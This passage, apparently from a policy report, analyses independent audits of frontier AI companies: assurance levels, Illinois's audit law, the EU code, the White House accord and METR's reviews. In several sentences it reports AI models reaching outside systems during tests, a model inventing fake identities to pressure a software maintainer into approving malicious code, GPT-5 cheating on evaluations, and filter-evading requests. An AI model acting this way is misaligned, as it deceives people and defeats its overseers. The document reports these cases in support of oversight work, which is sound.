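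*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds time as a separate limit, noting that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers in a hurry can't design new tests or fix broken ones, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability and may also overstate one. If they can query only a version that refuses dangerous requests, they may learn how well it refuses but nothing about what it could do. The paper therefore discusses giving testers a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusals.

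Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors access to company records and staff. Training logs show what the company built and how much computing power it used. Release checklists, approval emails and board minutes show who knew about a problem and what they decided. Interviews can reveal whether staff follow the written procedure.

Aviation shows why interviews with staff matter. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who represented the US regulator's interests inside the company, 39 percent reported undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. An inspector could not have learned this by examining an aircraft. Homewood and colleagues warn that AI staff may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, have signed confidentiality agreements or stand to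 gain financially from a release. Anonymous surveys and private interviews would help them speak openly.

Giving auditors deep access creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce the risk by making auditors work on site, recording which files they open, dividing secrets among team members, and running the auditors' tests on company servers so that the weights never leave. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors are to pass know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

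### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits can differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Each level includes the access auditors get at the levels below it.

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | Abilities that need skilled coaxing; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
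| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across several teams | Months at least | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Full internals of all models; training data; any process or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
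| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across the company; checks on the chips; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues accept that some other industries would not call AAL-1, the lowest level, an audit. They match AAL-2 to "reasonable assurance", the standard for ordinary financial audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which might mean those that had a system within three months of the best during the past year.

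Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper two levels.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and money is not the main obstacle. An auditor at these levels must be confident that the company has left nothing important out, and it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist. For example, one employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Engineers can also switch off a safety feature in moments, so the auditor has to keep watching after the first examination.

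Secrecy makes both problems harder. Arms inspectors have found that the information they most need is often what the other side most needs to hide. A company could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove a fact about its data without revealing the data, but these proofs still take too much computing power to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried another method, a secure enclave that hides the model from the tester and the test from the company, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

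Simpler measures include stationing auditors permanently inside the company, as the government does with supervisors at the largest American banks and nuclear plants, and rewarding whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. The AAL-4 date looks optimistic, because that level includes destroying sample chips to check for tampering.

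### One claim at four levels

Suppose Larkfield replaces its textbook questions with 150 questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. It then announces that its new model, with safeguards off, scored 54 percent, below its 60 percent threshold for serious help with biological weapons.

At **AAL-1**, the auditor spends three weeks querying the model with their own private questions and gets a similar score. They report that, with the time and access they had, they found no evidence of serious help. They take Larkfield's word that this is the model it will release and that 54 percent fairly summarizes the company's own tests.

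At **AAL-2**, the auditor reruns part of Larkfield's test and reads the logs. The Frontier Model Forum recommends rerunning tests especially when a result falls near a threshold, because small changes in wording can alter a score. The logs show that Larkfield ran the test five times, giving the model different instructions each time, and published the average. The model scored 49, 50, 52, 56 and 63 percent. The highest score matters most because an attacker would use whichever instructions worked best. If the auditor can rule out chance as the explanation for that score, the model is over the threshold.

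At **AAL-3**, auditors trace all of Larkfield's computing use and find a training run that nobody had mentioned. A research team had fine-tuned a copy of the model on laboratory notebooks for a drug project, and the copy scores 78 percent. Larkfield's announcement was about a different model, so even a truthful one would have left out the company's greatest biological risk.

At **AAL-4**, the auditors assume that executives want to hide the drug-project model and have altered the computing records. Chips that produce signed evidence of what they are running would make the records much harder to alter, and inspectors could visit the data centre unannounced.

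By then the auditors would know almost everything about what Larkfield built and how it scored. They still might not know whether 60 percent on these questions is the right threshold between a tolerable model and a dangerous one. More access to Larkfield's files would not solve this measurement problem.

### Why disclosure may not be enough

The argument that audits can do what public disclosure can't has four premises:

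1. Some facts that people need in order to judge a company's safety claims have to stay confidential.
2. Many of these facts mean little to anyone without expert training.
3. A company has too much to gain from releasing a model to be a reliable judge of its safety.
4. An independent expert can study the facts in private and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

The security risk of publishing attack methods supports the first premise. The need for expertise is also plausible, although watchdogs and rival engineers can already interpret much of what companies publish. The 737 MAX is a warning about self-assessment. The regulator had delegated so much authority to Boeing that the company itself certified 96 percent of the plane's parts.

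The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Financial auditors read highly sensitive records and publish opinions that investors use, but they also approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. On this evidence, audits at the two lower levels should do the most good at careless or overconfident companies and offer much less protection against a company determined to lie.

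Audits also depend on disclosure. If a company publishes only that it "thought about safety", an auditor can confirm the statement, but nobody is better off. A detailed public framework gives the auditor specific claims to check and lets outside readers notice questions the audit team forgot to ask.

### Findings that go out of date

Developers change their systems so often that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Readers of a March audit of Larkfield may learn little about what its customers are using in May.

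Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion state the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. If one of these changes materially, the conclusion would lapse or the auditor would review it. Auditors would assess slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, do extra reviews after a major release or incident, and use automated tools to watch for daily changes.

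This is a good answer in principle, but much of what it requires doesn't exist yet. There is no agreement on how big a change must be to trigger a review, so a company might make many small changes and never trigger one, much as it might avoid a new transparency report under the state laws. Testers have even had trouble keeping a model constant during a single evaluation. Brundage and colleagues describe companies updating models partway through, or substituting weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded. Early tools can detect some changes by comparing a model's answers over time, though they may miss changes to the software around it.

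Expiry conditions could still be useful before continuous monitoring is ready. A customer who reads that an audit covered version 3 can see that it doesn't cover version 4.

### What people read into a pass

Homewood and colleagues warn that an audit may wrongly clear a company and give its managers and the public a false sense of security. Even a correct result can mislead, because many people believe that a clean audit guarantees there is no fraud, when the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. Accountants call this the "expectations gap".

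The usual recommendation is that auditors state exactly what they did. Brundage and colleagues want each report to give its scope and assurance level, anything the auditor left out and why, and the reasoning behind the conclusion. Their model wording for assurance level AAL-1 begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence", then names one specific danger. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company.

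Careful wording will probably work for regulators, insurers and large customers, who have reasons to read the scope. It will work less well for everyone else, since a company can reduce three hedged paragraphs to "independently audited" on its website. Financial auditors already qualify their opinions, and the expectations gap persists. But the public would still have some false confidence without audits, because it would be relying on the company's own assurances. A cheap improvement would be to require any company that advertises an audit to state, in the same place, the assurance level and the main things the auditor did not examine.

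## Laws and pledges that call for audits

Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier AI developers to hire an independent auditor. California came close to requiring this in 2024. The European code of practice calls for outside testing of models but not for audits of whole companies. Six large companies have told the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026.

Depending on the law or pledge, an outsider may have to decide whether a company kept its promises, whether its controls work, or how dangerous a model is.

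### California's abandoned audits

SB 1047, a bill Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required annual audits from January 1, 2026. It mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Auditors would have checked whether developers complied with the bill's main safety duties. One of these was a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, so auditors would have had to judge how dangerous the model was. The bill would also have required a state agency to write binding rules for the audits and barred auditors from knowingly misrepresenting material facts in their reports.

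In his veto message, Newsom complained that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public false confidence if smaller models proved just as dangerous. The message contained no objection to audits.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, included a less strict audit requirement in SB 53 the following year, to start in 2030. Legislators removed it shortly before they passed the bill. Technology companies had argued in earlier fights that compulsory audits were too burdensome. New York's final RAISE Act, which the state rewrote to match SB 53, doesn't require audits either, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the three state laws.

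### What Illinois requires

Illinois legislators took up the idea in May 2026. The bill had Republican and Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that he did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law regulating AI developers.

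The duty applies only to large frontier developers. Each must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A developer must publish the results within 30 days of receiving them, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear long after the duty begins.

The Illinois General Assembly's text requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier AI safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The act does not create a licence or register for auditors. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, and frontier AI has no established equivalent,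 so the first auditors will largely have to work out their own methods.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor's main task is to say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act, which requires developers to follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal-use risk and avoid misleading statements. Levi et al. and Cooley both describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole act, but the incident-reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections are in other sections.

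An auditor might still examine how a developer handles incidents, because the developer's framework has to cover this. The drafters may also have intended a wider audit than they wrote, because the clause on federal substitutes for the Illinois rules requires audits of incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to "those required by this Act".

The act doesn't define substantial compliance. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, changes its framework and publishes the new version after 35 days instead of 30. Most auditors would probably call that minor. If Larkfield skipped one of the twelve tests it had promised to run before a major release, auditors could reasonably disagree. The report must describe any material deviation, explain why it happened and recommend improvements where the auditor has any, so readers could learn more from the list of deviations than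 from the overall verdict.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. This may be the most useful part of the audit. A company can publish every document on time even if its head of safety has no power to delay a release, and an auditor who interviews staff has a fair chance of finding this out.

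### Who sees the Illinois report, and what happens after a bad one

The developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed.

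Officials who ask for the report get access to it "with redactions", so they may see no more than the public does. But the act also exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from public-records requests, which suggests that officials can sometimes obtain them. The attorney general could presumably demand the full version in a lawsuit. The developer has to keep that version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

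A developer that skips a required audit faces the act's usual penalties. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which might be no more than the audit would have cost, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimates. The act sets no penalty for auditors who do poor work.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalties, so a critical report could reveal a violation, though the report is not itself one. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. The auditor is entitled to all material "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the act doesn't specify whether that includes privileged documents. A company worried about lawsuits would have a reason to send its most awkward safety discussions through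 its lawyers.

Illinois has at least provided money for officials to read the results, since large developers must share the cost of administering the act through annual fees. The act should also have effects outside Illinois, because a developer normally uses the same framework everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a national compliance standard in practice.

### Outside testing under the European code

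Cooley notes that the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online content, already requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits. The AI Act has no such requirement for companies that develop general-purpose models. The closest equivalent is in the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice.

A company that signs this chapter promises to test its models that pose systemic risk and to have qualified, independent outsiders test them too. The outsiders need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, and adequate security of their own. The company must give them enough access and time to do the work properly.

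Under one of two exceptions, a company may skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been tested. To show this, the company compares the models' benchmark scores and designs, and checks that it foresees no materially different dangers. A smaller, cheaper version of a tested model would often qualify.

A company may also go ahead if it searched early and couldn't find qualified evaluators. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could be important because few people do such testing, and several companies may want them in the same month.

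In either case, the company has to justify the missing tests in its Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so a company that avoids outside testing before release may still face it afterwards.

The code is stronger than the Illinois law on assessing the danger of a particular model, but weaker on checking the company as a whole. Under the code, outside evaluators examine what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The code requires internal assurance of the company's risk management, but external assurance only "as appropriate".

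In August 2025 the Commission's first list of signatories to the code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The list had no Chinese developers. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties, but it can propose another way to meet them and has made no promise about outside evaluators.

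### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached outside systems during testing (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

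The signed text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
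3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord did not include dates, but on December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House statement.

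| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

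As Stan points out, the audit itself has no deadline. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and receive its first report in 2028 without missing a deadline. The auditor will also be in place a month before the minimum standards are due, which could be useful if the company takes the auditor's advice on them. But an auditor who helps write the standards is then partly judging their own work.

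The accord doesn't name any auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). It also sets no test of independence or competence, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or send them to the government. A firm that only tests models might count as an "auditor or evaluator", although the December statement refers to an auditor.

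Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. State law may offer an indirect way to enforce the accord's promises, because SB 53 would require a company to keep them if it wrote them into its safety framework. That gives companies a reason to put the promises in a separate document.

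*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that experts including Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved the faith placed in it. It also notes that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate.

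Despite its gaps, the accord has two advantages over the Illinois act. Auditors should be in place a year earlier, and their job explicitly includes examining the controls meant to stop models from breaking into other people's systems. The Illinois act requires auditors to examine such controls only as far as the developer's framework or the general review of internal controls covers them. An auditor who examined these controls well at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 might have found the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face attack.

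### The same company under four texts

Larkfield followed its framework, and its model scored below the threshold on a textbook biology test, but the test did not measure the model's skill at giving practical laboratory advice. An auditor who asked only whether the company had followed its framework would not have found this gap.

| Text | What the outsider has to decide | Likely result for Larkfield |
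|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Whether Larkfield met its safety duties, including the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | A failure, if the auditor noticed the flaw in the test |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether Larkfield substantially complied with its framework and the publication rules | A pass |
| EU code of practice | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work | No pass or fail, but a good chance of finding the dangerous ability |
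| White House accord | Whether Larkfield's controls operate as intended | Probably a pass, since the test worked as Larkfield designed it |

A good Illinois auditor would mention the flaw anyway. But the act calls for recommendations on improving compliance, and Larkfield has complied. If legislators want auditors to say whether a company is safe, they will have to require that, and probably set a standard for judging safety. SB 1047 had one, "unreasonable risk", although companies complained that it was vague.

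### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft that Representative Lori Trahan co-wrote, would require audits every six months and override some state AI laws for three years.

Audits twice a year would suit a technology that changes so quickly. But Brundage and colleagues expect even a moderate-assurance audit to take months, so auditors would either work almost continuously or have to do less thorough audits. The override could also cancel state audits before anyone had learned from them. If it began in mid-2027 and covered Illinois's audit requirement, it would last until mid-2030 and displace the first two rounds of Illinois audits. That might be worthwhile if the federal audits were at least as thorough and started promptly.

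The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a separate House bill, has not become law either. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in November's midterm elections, so they will then control which bills reach a vote. To enact a bill, they will still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation on AI safety.

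Supporters of a law can point to a line in the document Trump signed: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Congress could do that fairly easily, but it would need to add what the accord lacks, such as a deadline for the report and a penalty for ignoring it. A law that only repeated the accord would still let each company decide what its controls were intended to do.

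### Where companies and campaigners stand

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought California should probably pass it.

Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's audit law, SB 315, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Their support is significant because both companies will have to pay for the audits and open their files. But the law is much easier for them to accept because auditors will mostly check whether each company follows rules it wrote for itself. Their support for the bill doesn't show what either company would think of an audit that judged safety directly.

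Meta refused to sign the European code, which calls for outside evaluators, but signed the American accord. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called it "a start". According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks instead treated the accord as if the job were done.

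Campaign groups generally want more than the companies have accepted. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, which included audits, and Americans for Responsible Innovation has criticised both SB 53 and the House draft. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, went further and told reporters that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. On that view, an auditor who reports to a company's own board would do little to reduce it.

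The usual objections to compulsory audits are cost and federal authority. Trump raised another after signing the accord, telling reporters it was "very hard" for somebody to come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex. He is right that few people can do it, but the accord depends on outsiders doing so. The difficulty seems a better reason to give auditors time, access and expert staff than to leave companies to check themselves.

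## What outside reviews of AI companies have found

Illinois's mandatory audits are more than a year away, so almost all outside reviews so far have been ones that companies agreed to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done many of the published reviews. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessment. Its published reviews usually cover one question at one company.

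### Reviewing Anthropic's own arguments

In the simplest kind of outside review, a company writes an argument that its models are safe and an outsider criticises it. Anthropic argued in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic chose the question, but it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public version left out.

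A later review was more critical. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it discovered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Readers of the published summary could not have found that mistake. METR also objected that AI might greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, long before it could do the work alone.

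In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying material private.

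### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's largest published review directly addressed the question of accelerated research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but did provide free use of its models.

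Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released, though it didn't ask to try those models and wasn't given the chance. Its access was roughly as deep as at AAL-2, the second of the four proposed assurance levels, but covered only one question.

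METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year, a rate 1.9 times as high would mean a rise of 19 points in the following year, or nearly two years of progress at the old pace.

| Basis for the estimate | Rate compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
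|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its competitors may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, where somebody can grade the answer. A model might improve quickly at these tasks without improving as quickly at deciding which research is worth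 doing.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. They are a good reason not to rely on how productive employees feel, because if staff really were 12 times faster at the work that limits progress, Anthropic's models should have been improving far more than twice as fast.

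Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding scores from recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. He argues that someone who looked only at public models could have attributed the gains to a single jump, whereas the internal models suggest a lasting change of pace.

### What Anthropic said in August

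METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate of the speedup was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

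The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, and even METR's later figures do not clearly contradict it. If the rate of progress doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level. But Anthropic left out its own doubt, which mattered because the figure was so close to two. From 2028, an Illinois auditor would probably be entitled to see both versions of such a report and could ask whether the difference made the public one misleading.

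METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

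METR published its review on November 5. Five days later, in an amended S-1 filing (the document a company submits before selling shares to the public), Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Under the policy, a company can meet the threshold by either observing enough acceleration or expecting it. Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It therefore accepted that the threshold had been met without conceding that the August report had been wrong. It's unclear how much METR's review contributed to the decision.

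### Evidence that readers cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's work, and used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

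METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This right matters more than the number of redactions. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI also had some passages removed, but Sato, a METR employee, listed them in general terms and said they did not affect the conclusions. In the Anthropic review, METR warned that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

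Anthropic's reason is plausible and worth taking seriously for anyone who fears the pace of AI development. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a rival.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

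Byrne's argument is stronger, because the danger Anthropic described comes from competitors reading the material, and a confidential copy need not reach them. The company could still worry about leaks. METR had two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key to publicly available models. METR's *Updates* say it believes no sensitive information was exposed. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few MPs or their technical advisers read the report at its offices. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

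### Tests by government institutes

In a written parliamentary answer on December 3, the British government confirmed that the UK's AI Security Institute still tests the most capable models before companies release them (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026). Companies take part voluntarily. In September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) included among its possible questions whether companies should decide if a model needs independent testing.

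In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method for hijacking the agent could have taken control of a session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to engineering changes.

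Anthropic similarly reported the same month that government testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests so that its filters missed them. The company said it redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

In these cases the testers found a specific fault, the company could reproduce it, and engineers knew what to change. Concerns about a company's pace of research or internal culture are much harder to resolve quickly. The accounts also come from the companies, which have more reason to publicise faults they have fixed than those they have not. A fuller record would include reported faults that companies did not fix.

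Outside testing also creates risks. During a test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into approving malicious code. Bot Mutiny attributes this account to Anthropic and reports that the institute's investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. The test was informative about the model, but it involved someone who had not agreed to take part. Testers need the same kind of containment they would expect of a developer.

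### Reviews at other companies

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 examined whether the model might deliberately do badly on a test. METR used AI to read GPT-5's written reasoning, judged that this was unlikely, and also caught the model cheating many times. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI. The company's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The checklist is a sensible way to learn what outsiders can't see, but it depends on the company answering honestly.

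In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot study of the risk of AI agents acting against the companies that run them. They let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no company withheld anything else important to the conclusions.

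In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since widened its coverage.

### What volunteering does to the evidence

The four companies in the pilot had the highest overall grades of the nine in the Future of Life Institute's index. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which got the lowest grades, did not take part. The overlap may be partly circular, since graders could have rewarded companies for letting in outside reviewers. Still, it suggests published reviews disproportionately cover companies that already do more about safety.

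Voluntary reviews can misstate how common a weakness is. If five of ten developers agree to be reviewed, reviewers might find a serious weakness at two of them. If four of the five that refused have the same weakness, the true rate is six in ten, but anyone who generalises from the published reviews will put it at four in ten. Reviews could instead overstate the rate if struggling companies were more willing to invite help, but the companies that have volunteered so far are not struggling.

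Selection is much less of a problem for an individual finding. METR showed that Anthropic's public report conveyed less doubt than its private one, and that is true however METR came to do the review. The finding is evidence that a company with a relatively good reputation for openness can still give readers an incomplete picture. It does not show how often other companies do so, and a favourable review of Anthropic would not have been a reason to trust xAI.

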